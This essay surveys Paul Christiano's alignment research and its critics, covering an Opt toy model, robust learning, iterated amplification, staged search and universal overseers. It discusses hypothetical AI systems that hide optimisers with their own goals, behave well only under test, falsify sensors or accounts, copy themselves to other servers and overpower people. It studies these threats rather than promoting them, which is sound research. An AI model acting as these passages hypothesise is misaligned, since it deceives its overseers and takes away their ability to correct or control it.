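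A developer would rather have a planner that never pays a bribe. Finding one requires answering the question "is there a planner that behaves well in every situation?" This question belongs to a class called Σ2P, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP. To score one planner, U would have to find that planner's worst situation, a search that Opt could do if U were allowed to call it. But Opt accepts only ordinary programs, not programs that call Opt, a limit that alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out in the comments. Without a nested call, U has to try every situation, so finding a 40-bit planner takes 40 × 2^40 checks, or about 44 trillion. If Opt could run inside itself, 40 × 40 = 1,600 checks would be enough.

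Shlegeris noted that a developer can still get a weaker guarantee. The developer finds a policy by any method, uses Opt to search for an input on which the policy behaves badly, and refuses to run it if Opt finds one. In the worst case, the system does nothing. This protects the careful firm from its own planner, but the firm still loses the market if every planner fails the test while its rival sells lamps.

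The firm could also add each bad situation to a list, ask Opt for a planner that behaves well in every listed situation, test the new planner, and repeat. Each round takes two calls, and nothing in the model guarantees that a few rounds will be enough.

A similar problem arises with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) asked how many times a developer must call an ordinary learning algorithm to get a classifier that stays correct when an adversary alters its inputs. If the adversary can choose among K alterations of each input, their method needs a number of calls that grows as (log K)². They also proved that, in the worst case, every method needs a number that grows at least as fast as log K. With 2^40 possible alterations, these come to roughly 1,600 and 40 calls,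 ignoring constant factors. Robustness therefore takes far fewer calls than brute force, but no fixed number is enough for every K.

Montasser and colleagues got a better result by pairing a learner that improves after each mistake with an oracle that finds its mistakes. The number of calls then no longer depends on K. Opt could serve as that oracle, so repeated testing may work better than the nested question suggests. But in their setting each training example comes with its correct category, and the lamp firm has no comparable list of good plans.

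Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that real neural networks can have the same gap between finding a failure and preventing one. For a common type of network, deciding whether a small change to an input can fool it is as hard as any problem in NP. Finding weights so that no small change can fool the network, even on a single input, is as hard as any problem in Σ2P. They avoided the extra difficulty with a system that attacks its own classifier each time an input arrives, which is similar to Shlegeris's test before running. These results describe the worst case. On small image classifiers, seven ordinary attack methods together overestimated the smallest change needed to fool the classifier by less than 5 per cent on average.

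Amplification also involves nested questions, because each answer can depend on the answers to further questions. Dai suspected that this puts it above NP, and Christiano agreed. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares such schemes by assuming a human who can reliably solve only problems that take a modest number of steps. Under that assumption, and with perfect training, amplification could handle much deeper nesting than the planner question needs, so a single call to Opt is unlikely to replace it.

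Dai also used these classes to argue that Christiano might never find a fundamental obstacle, because aligned AI could be impossible even if no short argument shows it. In cryptography, individual researchers find flaws in ciphers, and the whole field holds contests to design good ones, but nobody knows how to prove that every cipher faster than a certain speed is insecure. Christiano replied that when a design problem is impossible there is often an identifiable reason, though he granted there might not be. He also pointed out that NP contains problems nobody can solve without special structure to exploit, so belonging to a harder class doesn't determine how hard this problem is.

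### Programs with goals of their own

When Opt returns a program, the developer learns that it scored well but not how it works. A commenter, Ofer, objected that the program might contain an optimiser with its own goals. Christiano had raised the same worry in *Open question* (2018) about a program that predicts well only because it has realised that good predictors survive. In the toy model, M could already be such a program before the developer searches for any policy.

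Christiano replied that Opt can search for the bad behaviour. If people can test whether a program behaves badly on a given input, they can ask Opt to find an input on which it does. Ofer answered that a deceptive program would behave well whenever it detected a test. Christiano thought Opt would still catch such a program. A planner that pays bribes only when it sees a genuine bank statement still misbehaves on one of the possible inputs, and Opt would find that input. A planner that behaves well on every input is safe to use whatever its goals are.

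This reply holds for Opt, but it relies on an ability that real developers lack. For example, a real network could behave well except when its input contains the two prime factors of some enormous number. Opt would find those factors immediately, but ordinary testing would almost certainly never produce them.

Ofer still doubted that anyone could write a program that judges every possible input and output. Christiano said that this was the hope, and that developers would mostly get such a program from Opt. They might, for example, change the original call so that it returned a policy along with extra functions that make the policy easier to check. He added that anyone who could not judge behaviour on a single input would be in trouble even without hidden optimisers, because they could not score the policy properly. His reply reduces Ofer's problem to the unsolved problem of judging one action.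 Developers would also still need some reason to trust a judge produced by Opt, which produced the policy too.

Ofer had allowed that the smallest or fastest program for a task might never contain an optimiser of this kind. Christiano suspected in 2018 that this was true of the fastest program, because working out whether to predict well takes time, and a faster program would go straight to the answer "yes". In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that the fastest program for a varied set of tasks can still behave deceptively if the fastest method is to train a new model for each task and that training sometimes produces a deceptive model. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the fastest program would train anything, since it could simply contain good rules for each task. Hubinger's result depends on an assumption about fast programs that nobody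 has established, but it does mean that speed can't be taken as a guarantee against deception.

### Later results and gradual training

Nobody seems to have solved the Opt problem since 2019 or proved that it has no solution. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys a growing number of worst-case results showing that no general method can efficiently check whether an AI meets a safety requirement. Many of these results would not hold in a world with Opt. For instance, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that filtering harmful requests from outside a model can be computationally infeasible, but the proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that would be false if Opt existed.

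*How to safely use an optimizer* addresses a related problem, in which the box is untrustworthy and may choose a dangerous answer from among the good ones. It proposes adding a random requirement that excludes most answers. Suppose a billion lamp plans are good enough, a thousand of them are dangerous, and the requirement lets through one plan in a million. About a thousand good plans remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most one in a thousand. The method fails if Wentworth is right that most effective plans are harmful. It also settles for a good enough plan instead of the best one, so a careless rival with a reliable box would still have the better plan.

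Unlike Opt, real training proceeds by small steps, and Christiano thought this might make alignment easier. At every step, the current model can help score the next small change without a separate search. Dai asked what would stop a change from making the model worse at scoring. Christiano proposed training on both jobs at once, with perhaps half the weight on the main task and half on the questions that come up in scoring. He acknowledged that those questions keep changing during training, and that learning both jobs must not be much harder than learning one. He also saw a reason for doubt, since one step of gradual training is much like generating a few options and keeping the best, and it would be odd if people could align the gradual process but not the simple choice.

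Training a network in small steps also leaves a history that can be studied. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its finished code except what it does. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives this as a reason to watch networks during training and record each new structure as it forms. Opt produces its answer all at once, so there would be no intermediate steps to record.

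Christiano now leads the centre, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he bets that explaining what a network does is not much harder than finding the network. This is similar to his requirement in the toy model that π+ be only slightly longer than π. He gives the bet less than even odds, and gives the centre about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

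The toy model also makes every other source of capability look nearly worthless. Suppose the careful firm's managers know enough about lamps to settle 10 of the 40 choices correctly before they search. Their knowledge reduces the number of predictions needed from 40 to 30 with Opt, but from 1.1 trillion to about 1.1 billion with brute force. Christiano suggested also studying the brute-force version, where he expected it to be easier for an aligned system to compete. Real search lies between the two, and the closer it is to brute force, the more an aligned system can gain from knowledge its rival lacks.

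## How an overseer could run the same search inside iterated amplification

Christiano would let a careful developer keep search and most of the other machinery that makes an unaligned system strong. People with AI helpers, rather than a simple score, would direct it. To find out what has to change, he began with a specific dangerous design.

### The unaligned benchmark

Christiano published the design in March 2018. Developers train its parts together:

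- A generative model predicts what the AI will observe if it takes certain actions.
- A reward model predicts how people would score a sequence of actions and observations.
- A policy suggests promising next actions, and a value function estimates how well things will go from a given point.

At the lamp firm, the generative model would predict the sales reports and emails the managers would see after a price cut. The reward model would predict the mark the managers would give that result. A tree search would then choose the actions, and the policy would learn to predict those choices, as in AlphaZero. The managers would keep marking the sequences that looked most promising, and their marks would become new data for the reward model.

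Christiano thought that such a system, with powerful enough networks, could plausibly outcompete people decisively. He also gave several reasons not to build it.

One problem is that the search selects plans that look good to people. As the system improves, people stop understanding its individual actions and can judge only the predicted results, which they see through a narrow set of sensors. Making those sensors show a thriving firm is usually easier than making the firm thrive. Managers who understood every step could spot the one that corrupted the accounts, but Christiano saw no hope of this with complicated plans. The AI might cooperate with an outside attacker who falsified the figures, or put a copy of itself on another server to arrange the attack. Because the search keeps whatever people rate highly, it works directly toward finding such schemes.

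Changing what the managers reward does not obviously help. They could reward outcomes in which people stay in control, but at best they can tell whether people appear to be in control and feel that they are. If people can appear and feel in control when they are not, the AI earns the most reward by taking control while keeping up that appearance. The managers could instead reward outcomes that are good in themselves, but they would then have to evaluate the whole world, far into the future, from what they could see on a screen.

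The networks may also learn the wrong goals. Christiano expected training to first produce a jumble of rules of thumb that correlate with high scores, and then networks that use those rules to reason about outcomes. Many networks with wrong goals would do well in training. In unfamiliar conditions, such a network could use a powerful search to pursue the wrong goal. More training would teach it more precisely what people want, but it might use that knowledge only to appear helpful, without changing its goals.

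These two problems could also combine. The reward model might be accurate on familiar cases but give very high scores to some strange ones. To reach the strangest cases, the AI would need a lot of control over what it observes, and so over its surroundings. Developers could correct the errors they found and make the sensors harder to tamper with. Christiano worried that after enough of these fixes, the only way left for the AI to control its observations would be to overpower people.

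### Three repairs and their conditions

Christiano's repairs apply to the search, the reward and the reliability of the networks.

He would replace the tree search with a form of amplification that he hoped would keep the system aligned. The system would still consider many possibilities before acting, but people working with copies of the current model would decide how to consider them. An amplified overseer would supply the reward, taking into account why the AI chose an action as well as what the screens would show. He would also use several methods to stop the networks failing in unfamiliar conditions. Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a network misbehaves and training it to do better on them. Verification means trying to prove facts about its behaviour, and transparency tools let people inspect its workings.

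The repaired design is competitive if amplification chooses actions about as well as tree search does, the overseer's reward produces behaviour as effective as the benchmark's, and none of these replacements adds much overhead. In particular, the reliability methods must not use much of the networks' capacity or training time.

For the system to be safe, well-behaved helpers must not combine into a badly behaved overseer, and a well-behaved overseer must not define a reward that encourages bad behaviour. The reliability methods must then remove any bad behaviour that training still produces. Christiano had not settled what should count as "bad", but his leading candidate was incorrigibility, which roughly means resisting people's attempts to understand and correct the system. He presented all this as research problems he had yet to solve, including informed oversight, the problem of knowing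 why an AI chose what it did.

### What Christiano took from Go

The idea of replacing tree search came partly from DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which itself used tree search. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes how it learned Go without human games by the same loop of search and training. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 steps of tree search, guided by its network's guesses about which move the program would choose and who would win. Better guesses made the next search stronger, which gave the network a better target to learn from.

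Christiano saw this as amplification and distillation. The search amplifies the network, and training distils the search's choice back into the network. The method needs only a procedure that improves the current policy, which training can then apply repeatedly. If developers had a procedure that also kept the policy aligned, the same loop could produce a system that was both powerful and aligned.

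He did not think tree search was such a procedure. He wrote that using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a policy think for longer might preserve it if the policy already wanted, in some sense, to be aligned.

A commenter pointed out that Go has an advantage amplification lacks. Someone wins every simulated game, even if both players move at random, so the program always gets some accurate information about how well it is doing. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said this was partly why he ran his experiments with Shlegeris and Amodei.

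### Searching a deep tree in stages

In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, Dai asked whether amplification could reproduce creative insight. Dai supposed that the brain finds sudden solutions through a search guided by concepts and rules of thumb built up over a lifetime. People cannot inspect these, so they cannot pass them on to helpers as instructions. A system trained by reinforcement learning could learn its own, and an aligned system made from explicit steps might then fall behind.

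Christiano replied that if reinforcement learning can produce creative behaviour, so can amplification. He said that someone who did not care about alignment could have the amplified overseer search every possibility, which would give the method the same structure as reinforcement learning. Dai objected that this would be exponentially slow. Christiano answered that AlphaZero also has an exponentially large tree to search, and explores only a small part of it at a time.

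William Saunders, an alignment researcher, spelled out how this could work. Suppose a full lamp plan consists of 30 yes-or-no choices. With two branches at each choice, the tree has 2^30 leaves, or about 1.07 billion complete plans. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Let the amplified system solve small planning problems with 10 choices by checking all 1,024 possibilities.
2. Distil the results into a new model, which learns to recognise branches that are not worth exploring.
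3. Amplify the new model and give it problems with 20 choices, skipping the branches it has learned to rule out.
4. Distil again, then go on to problems with 30 choices.

If the learned pruning reduces the average number of branches worth following from 2 to 1.4, a search 20 choices deep would reach 1.4^20 leaves, or about 840. At 30 choices it would reach 1.4^30, or about 24,000, roughly one forty-thousandth of the full tree. The 1.4 is illustrative, and a real problem might allow much more pruning or none.

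The developer would need many searches at each stage to train the models. Even 10,000 searches at each of the three depths would visit only about 260 million leaves in total, a quarter as many as one exhaustive search of the deepest tree. After training, the developer would have a model it could use on new problems of the same kind.

The reduction depends heavily on how good the pruning is. With an average of 1.7 branches, the search 30 choices deep would reach about 8.2 million leaves. Growth is also still exponential, so at 60 choices even the 1.4-branch search would reach nearly 590 million. To keep going deeper, the system has to learn something in each round that reduces the computation needed in the next.

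AlphaZero also saves work by estimating how good a position is without searching any further. If a model learns to predict what a search 10 choices deep would find, the next search can go 10 deep and call the model at each of its 1,024 leaves, which gives roughly the benefit of a search 20 deep. Another round of distillation extends this to 30. If the predictions were perfect, the developer could keep adding 10 choices of depth without any single search needing more compute. In practice, distillation loses some information each time, and the errors can build up.

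Christiano and colleagues tested the method on problems that a program can split into smaller ones. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the model has to work out an item's position after up to 63 shuffles. The question of where an item will be after 40 shuffles splits into two: where it will be after 20, and where 20 more will move it from there. The model learns the short cases first and uses them to answer longer ones. Each training step splits a question only once, so the developer never runs the full tree of subquestions.

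On all five problems tested, amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

These results support the claim that repeated amplification and distillation can take little compute when each answer helps with a slightly harder question. They are weaker evidence about open-ended search, because a hand-written program split the problems in place of a person, and a good way to split them was already known. Errors also carried over from easier questions to harder ones, because answering a harder question correctly requires several easier answers to be right.

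### A shortcut that the next round cannot use

Dai gave an example in which the computation needed for the staged search does not fall. A system searches for a bit string s that solves a problem described by another string, t. After one round of training, the model has learned that the first bit of s nearly always depends on whether t contains an odd or even number of ones. It can then solve problems of the size it was trained on in about half the time by trying the likelier first bit before the other.

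In the next round, the strings are one bit longer, say 21 bits instead of 20. The overseer splits the problem in two, asking one copy of the model for a solution that starts with 0 and another for a solution that starts with 1. The model now contains information that would help the overseer choose which half to try first, but the overseer doesn't know to ask for it. That information doesn't help either copy, because the overseer has already fixed the first bit. Each copy still has to search the remaining 20 bits, or about a million possibilities.

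Saunders proposed that, before searching either half, the overseer ask how likely a search from that partial solution is to succeed. The model can learn from the results of earlier searches to answer this quickly. If it gives strings starting with 0 a 95 per cent chance and strings starting with 1 a 5 per cent chance, the overseer searches the strings starting with 0 first. The overseer has then used the rule about odd and even numbers without learning what the rule is. AlphaZero similarly uses its value estimates to decide which moves to explore.

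The fix improves the average case but not the worst one, since the solution may be in the half that looked unlikely. Dai also objected that it works only for knowledge in a form the overseer has anticipated. For example, the model might have learned to run an algorithm, G, that lists guesses to check in order. It isn't clear how asking about partial solutions would make good use of G.

A model that can run G could use it to answer Saunders's question, for example by counting how many of the best guesses start with 0. But the overseer would then be using G indirectly, one bit at a time, when it could have tried the first few guesses on the list. Saunders thought that a small set of general questions might capture enough of what the model knew. He pointed out that AlphaGo's original move predictor only had to learn enough to improve the tree search, not everything the human experts knew. Alternatively,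 a model that had learned G on short problems might be able to apply it directly to longer ones.

He conceded that this second route depends on how capable the model is. Over some range of ability, an unaligned system might solve a problem that an aligned one trained in stages could not. He hoped that developers could get past this range. He also thought the debate needed a concrete problem that people can solve but staged search cannot. Finding an input that produces a given output from a secure hash function wouldn't qualify. Staged search can't do it, because solving small cases doesn't help with large ones, but people can't do it either.

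*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* later gave a human example. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes he could not explain. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them correct, so explicit reasoning was enough to check his work. The post expressed doubt that splitting questions into explicit steps could reproduce the intuition that found the results.

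A commenter guessed that an amplified overseer facing an AI with Ramanujan's abilities would have to work out how the AI reasoned and then copy that reasoning. The computation this requires could grow faster than the computation needed to run the AI, since the overseer might first have to discover new theory to explain why the method succeeded. Distillation avoids the problem where a model can learn the intuition from examples, but if the amplified overseer cannot find any solutions to serve as examples, the next model has nothing to imitate.

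Staged search is therefore most promising for problems where small successes are possible and help with larger ones. Christiano was content for amplification to fail at tasks that a reinforcement learner could not solve either.

### Climbing in steps or training the strong system directly

Before Dai gave his example, Yudkowsky had objected to building up ability in stages. In a 2017 Facebook exchange, he argued that a learning process powerful enough to predict complicated human judgements could already produce a mind with its own goals. He thought this mind would defeat its makers before they completed even one step of a scheme like amplification.

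Christiano agreed that an arbitrarily powerful black box would be deadly, but he was optimistic because developers would not have to deal with one all at once. Before anyone tried to train an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they could have an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 to help oversee it. Gradient descent improves a network little by little, so a slightly weaker system would always be available. The aim was to start with an aligned system and keep it aligned at every step.

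Buck Shlegeris then guessed how Yudkowsky would answer. Even the first useful step might need a learner powerful enough to contain dangerous optimisers. Also, a developer who built an IQ 200 system by imitating a long series of slightly weaker ones would probably not be competitive, so someone else would build one directly unless developers coordinated to an unlikely degree.

Christiano replied that the first step needed only a system below human level, similar to those that already existed. He argued that anyone who thought it would fail should be able to say what such systems could not do. As for the long series of steps, he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, the most impressive result in reinforcement learning at the time. It became strong through a sequence of players, each learning to imitate the improved play of the one before.

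Shlegeris, still speaking for Yudkowsky, doubted that the neural networks of the day could help much with human tasks unless developers added features such as attention, memory and planning. He thought those additions would bring in the dangerous optimisers. The 2018 experiments used a network built around attention, and it learned to answer the split-up questions. But those questions were much simpler than the human tasks he had in mind, so this is only weak evidence against his concern.

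AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that training in steps need not be slow. It also suggests that stepwise and direct training are less distinct than the objection assumes, because earlier versions of a gradually trained network can serve as helpers without the separate searches Opt would need.

The main overhead is then oversight. A comment on *three kinds of competitiveness*, apparently by Christiano, suggests that this overhead could perhaps be kept near the target of 10 per cent if the overseer has to judge only a minority of the system's attempts, because much of what a system learns is how to affect its environment.

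If judging one plan takes 20 times as much computation as generating it and training on it, checking one plan in 200 increases total computation by 10 per cent, and checking one in 10 increases it by 200 per cent. The same overseer can therefore add a little computation or a prohibitive amount, depending on how much the system can learn between checks, which the comment calls a big open question.

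A rival might also use the whole method without the precautions. One commenter on Christiano's Go post expected a large gap between the two developers, because the careful one can distil only into models that people have reason to trust, while the rival can use whatever learning method performs best, including an automated search for new network designs. The commenter gave a 5 per cent chance that building an aligned system by a narrow form of amplification would take at most twice as long as building an unrestricted one, a 30 per cent chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long.

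Those figures are guesses about development time, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way. Christiano had estimated a chance of perhaps as high as 50 per cent that his basic strategy could eventually train harmless versions of the best model-free reinforcement learners. Both estimates leave a good chance of failure. AlphaGo Zero is not evidence for one over the other, because nobody had to restrict its training to keep it aligned.

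### What the cheaper search would find

Go also gives no way to tell whether each step preserves alignment. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) observes that people usually measure a Go program's success on a single scale, without separating what it is trying to do from how well it does it. But a lamp planner can get better at earning high marks while getting worse at serving the managers.

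Christiano had conceded to Dai that this was the hard part. He hoped people would use their helpers to think for longer, rather than simply look for the action that scored best.

Eric Langlois, one of the prize winners, thought an overseer could easily slip into running this search. For example, a manager might ask one helper what would happen if the firm took some action, ask another how good that outcome would be, and then repeat both questions for the next action. Each question is reasonable, but repeating them amounts to searching over actions by their outcomes. If the manager misjudges even a few outcomes, the search can find them. Langlois doubted that anyone could write rules for using the helpers that would prevent this.

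His winning argument was that limiting what each helper sees may not protect the whole system. Attackers can sometimes make a harmless program do almost anything by running small pieces of its existing code in a new order. Similarly, an input might lead a large collection of helpers to carry out a harmful computation together, even though no single helper saw enough to be corrupted. Showing each helper less could also make such an input harder to notice.

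In the critique MIRI published, Yudkowsky complained more generally that Christiano's answers tended to settle one difficulty while making others worse. He could not see a single version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once. Saunders's fix shows why this worry is reasonable. It reduces the computation that search needs by relying on knowledge the overseer cannot inspect, and Saunders himself thought that learning such knowledge imperfectly might cause alignment problems.

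The fix also depends on what counts as success. For the lamp firm, success would mean a plan that the managers approve. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but the managers would mistakenly approve it. The full tree of 1.07 billion plans would contain about a thousand of these, while a random sample of 24,000 would probably contain none. A pruned search, however, keeps the branches most likely to win approval, and those can include the harmful plans that the managers would approve. Staged search may therefore make the search practical without making the chosen plan safe to carry out.

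## Whether the overseer can know what the search has found

An overseer can mark down a harmful plan only if it can tell that the plan is harmful. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a particular design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse every design they don't understand and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them. A firm that always refuses will fall behind a rival that approves.

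Christiano's proposed solution is an overseer that can follow the argument because it knows everything the AI knows. His hopes for safe search depend on whether people and their helpers can form such an overseer.

### What it means to know at least as much

Christiano tried to define this property, ascription universality, in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). In his definition, C is any computation, such as a program that searches for lamp plans, and A is a system that answers questions, such as a manager with many AI helpers. No fixed A can know more than every possible C, so A gets more resources when C is more complex. A[C] is the version of A used for a given C. A is ascription universal if A[C] is better informed than C for every C.

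To learn what A believes, people ask it and accept its answer. C may not answer questions, or may lie, so someone has to ascribe beliefs to it from how it behaves or how it works inside. An observer who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth, while one who assumes that it is trying to play like a human might infer something else. Christiano requires A[C] to be better informed than C under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, and a way is reasonable if it doesn't itself work out the answers it credits to C. A program that answers "yes" to everything will say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to credit it with knowing the theorem.

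One commenter objected that nobody can deduce a system's beliefs from its outputs without assuming something about how rational it is. Christiano's definition mostly avoids this, because it doesn't require there to be a fact about what C really believes. Ascribing silly beliefs to C does no harm, since beliefs that don't reflect any real computation are easy to improve on.

To define "better informed", let E be our own expectations, E_A the overseer's beliefs and E_C the beliefs ascribed to C. The overseer's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X,

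E[X | information about E_A and E_C] = E[E_A[X] | the same information].

Whatever we learn about the two sets of beliefs, our best estimate of X is the estimate we expect the overseer to have.

Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a lamp plan would lead to falsified accounts at 5 per cent, while the planner's inner workings suggest an estimate of 90 per cent. If the overseer dominates the planner, managers who hear both numbers should still believe 5 per cent. They can do so only if they think the overseer has already taken account of whatever led the planner to 90 per cent. If the planner's number would change their minds, the planner may have information that the overseer missed.

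### Why a trick should fail

Christiano's example of a trick is a computer design with a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. If C proposed the design because the backdoor would work, C in some sense knows about the backdoor. A[C] must know about it too, and can reject the design. C might instead exploit a flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as too much optimism about certain kinds of project. A[C] would then know about that flaw too, and if it kept reasoning the same way, Christiano would say it had in some sense endorsed that reasoning.

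The definition implies only that we have no reason to expect C to find an attack that A[C] misses. A trick could still succeed if C makes an assumption that A[C] considers silly and turns out to be right. Christiano thought this property was enough, because people worry about AI safety when they have a reason to expect something bad, and the property would remove that reason.

A search that tries enough plans may still find one that fools the overseer by luck. Christiano responds by treating the whole search, including the selection, as the computation that the overseer must dominate.

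Evan Hubinger gave another reason to include the whole process. Training could search for ways to betray people and store the results in a network as something like a table, with a response for each situation. People wouldn't say that a table believes anything about betrayal, so an overseer could dominate the table and still miss the danger. Christiano agreed that the overseer needs to dominate the process that made the table, and that this can be much harder.

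The careful firm therefore needs an overseer that can keep up with a search through ten million plans. Christiano wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, perhaps needing some constant k times C's computing budget. Even then, if the search takes 1,000 hours of computing and a separate overseer takes 1,100, the careful firm uses more than twice as much computing as a rival that only searches. To avoid this, the overseer has to reuse much of the search's work or check only a small sample of plans.

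### Learning what an opaque program knows

An overseer can't ignore a program it doesn't understand. Suppose a computation searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels photographs well, then runs that program on a new photograph. People may not know how the program works, but its record gives them good reason to trust it. If it has detected a curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs, a universal overseer must know that too.

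Christiano thought HCH could do this by reasoning from the same data. In his simplest case, the winning program makes short deductions from assumptions such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow the deductions and check how well they predict the past data. If they predict it well, the assumptions are probably true, and HCH can use them to reach the program's other conclusions.

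Knowing what the search has found becomes harder when a program's knowledge takes an unfamiliar form. For example, a program might simulate every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob. The simulation would contain a lot of information about them, but nothing in it would be labelled "Alice". The overseer would have to search for a way to translate facts about atoms into facts about people. Christiano hoped that finding this translation would be not much harder than finding the simulation.

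Christiano also imagined a program that predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to mathematical rules and reading the forecast from one corner. The other entries may contain accurate information about the world, but the overseer doesn't know what any row stands for. The overseer could look for a translation of the table that explains both why it obeys its rules and why the forecasts are good. A single explanation of both facts may be simpler than two separate ones, and therefore more likely to be true. Christiano called this reasoning speculative. An argument for why the program works might be much longer than the program, and some successful methods might have no such argument.

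An overseer doesn't need to understand everything about how a program works. In a later discussion, Christiano said that people probably know everything a linear regression has learned, even though running the regression is much easier than choosing its coefficients by hand. An overseer may also trust an intuition like Ramanujan's because its results keep turning out to be true. The overseer has to know more when the process behind the intuition also contains facts the overseer can't check. A process might produce true statements to earn people's trust while planning to exploit it later, and the statements wouldn't reveal the plan.

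A questioner worried that "this process is right" might be little more probable than "this process is right only where I can check it". An overseer that was 90 per cent sure at each of 20 independent rounds of amplification would have only about a 12 per cent chance of being right every time. Christiano replied that a process that is wrong about what people can't check is probably not catastrophic unless it is also trying to cause harm. This lowers the standard an overseer has to meet, but ordinary errors could still make the careful firm's plans worse than its rival's.

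Christiano was more optimistic about programs that design other programs. If a planner designs a new search method because it has good reasons to think the method will work, an overseer that knows what the planner knows also has those reasons. He was much more worried about methods that "just work" for no reason anyone can state. Open-ended search can easily produce such methods because it selects methods by their results.

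### Giving the overseer access to the system

Informed oversight is the problem of giving a stronger overseer enough information about a weaker system to judge its actions. In Christiano's early example, an AI has to write an original story but copies one from an obscure book. The overseer may be much more capable than the AI and still rate the story highly, because it would have to search every book to find the source. A universal overseer, meaning one that knows whatever the AI knows, would know that the story was copied.

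If the overseer has this property, there is a short argument that its marks will encourage good behaviour. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a. The overseer gives each action the reward

r(a) = E_A[U(a)],

which is how good it expects the action to be. Suppose training produces a system that always picks the action with the higher reward, and it picks honest advertising over bribery. The overseer must then believe that honest advertising is better. Since we trust the overseer's beliefs over the system's and over our own, we should believe so too.

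To get this information in practice, developers could train the overseer's helpers together with the system, let them share its weights, and show them its internal activity and training data. Christiano didn't think any of the practical designs in his 2019 post would be universal without further ideas. He considered it far from obvious that an overseer looking at the same data as the system would capture, through explicit reasoning, everything the system had learned from it.

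Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a way to discourage misconduct that the overseer will rarely detect. It requires a set of hints that always includes at least one that would reveal the misconduct. In the story example, the hints could be the titles of a million books. If the overseer checks one at random, it has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the copied book. When it does, it gives a penalty more than a million times as large as the benefit of copying, so the expected penalty exceeds the benefit.

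The proposal also assumes that the system correctly understands the modified rewards. This assumption could easily fail in training, where a system might copy thousands of stories without ever receiving the penalty. Saunders left open how to estimate the chance of detection and how to find a suitable set of hints for more general cases. A list of payments to check might cover outright bribes, but nobody has a list that covers every trick an open-ended search could find.

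An overseer that needs a lot of computation could also make the system itself weaker. One participant in the discussions of informed oversight imagined a system that learned to approximate its overseer's judgement and then searched for actions that would win approval according to this approximation. A complicated judgement takes more computation to approximate than a simple score, so the system could test fewer candidate actions than an unaligned rival with the same computer.

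Even a universal overseer knows only what the system knows now. A network that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of some enormous number may not currently intend to misbehave, and the overseer doesn't have the factors to test it with. Christiano suggested describing a situation in which the system has seen the factors, without having to produce them, and asking how it would behave. He called such descriptions pseudo-inputs. They have to cover every dangerous case but exclude descriptions that no system could respond to acceptably, such as "the AI has just killed everyone".

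### Search that starts inside the overseer

The overseer can develop a dangerous search of its own. HCH could contain 10^100 people passing messages to one another. Some ideas would spread because they prompted people to repeat them, whether or not they were true. Christiano thought selection of ideas among so many people could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. It might create something that had its own goals and acted through people who didn't share them.

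He proposes protecting the process by filtering every answer. Before a group of helpers returns an answer, other helpers read a record of how the group reached it. They look for the best argument that something went wrong and decide whether it is convincing. They do this three times, and if most of the checks find a problem, the group returns a blank. The filter also protects the checkers, because their own answers pass through it. An idea that takes over a group contains, in some sense, the reason the takeover works. Checkers who are universal with respect to smaller groups would therefore know that reason too.

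Suppose a group goes wrong one time in a million, and a check takes ten times as much work and is ten times as likely to go wrong, or one time in 100,000. If the three checks fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is about

3 × (1/100,000)^2 = 3 in ten billion.

The checks are therefore much more reliable than the group they protect.

The calculation doesn't apply when the same message can corrupt all three checks, and an unaligned search would look for such messages. A participant in a later discussion of HCH thought the more likely danger was a pattern of thought that repairs itself when people pass it on imperfectly. A precise sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes people would soon die out, because small copying errors would ruin it. But a persuasive bad argument could survive many retellings, and nobody would need to design it.

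### The bureaucracy of one-day workers

Yudkowsky doubted that a large group of helpers could understand a difficult idea at all. He imagined intelligent workers who know only arithmetic. Each can learn algebra in a day, but is then replaced by someone else. He asked how such workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks.

Hessian-free optimisation uses second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes. A network with a million weights has a trillion of them, in a table called the Hessian, and the method gets useful information from this table without writing it out. Yudkowsky chose the method because it has no everyday equivalent. A worker without calculus can understand a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky didn't think any metaphor would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for that worker to use it in a design. He also thought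 workers without calculus would be very unlikely to invent one.

The workers could still produce the method by running a program by hand without understanding it, but then their good intentions would not affect the result. Even if they were free to change any step they disliked, they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

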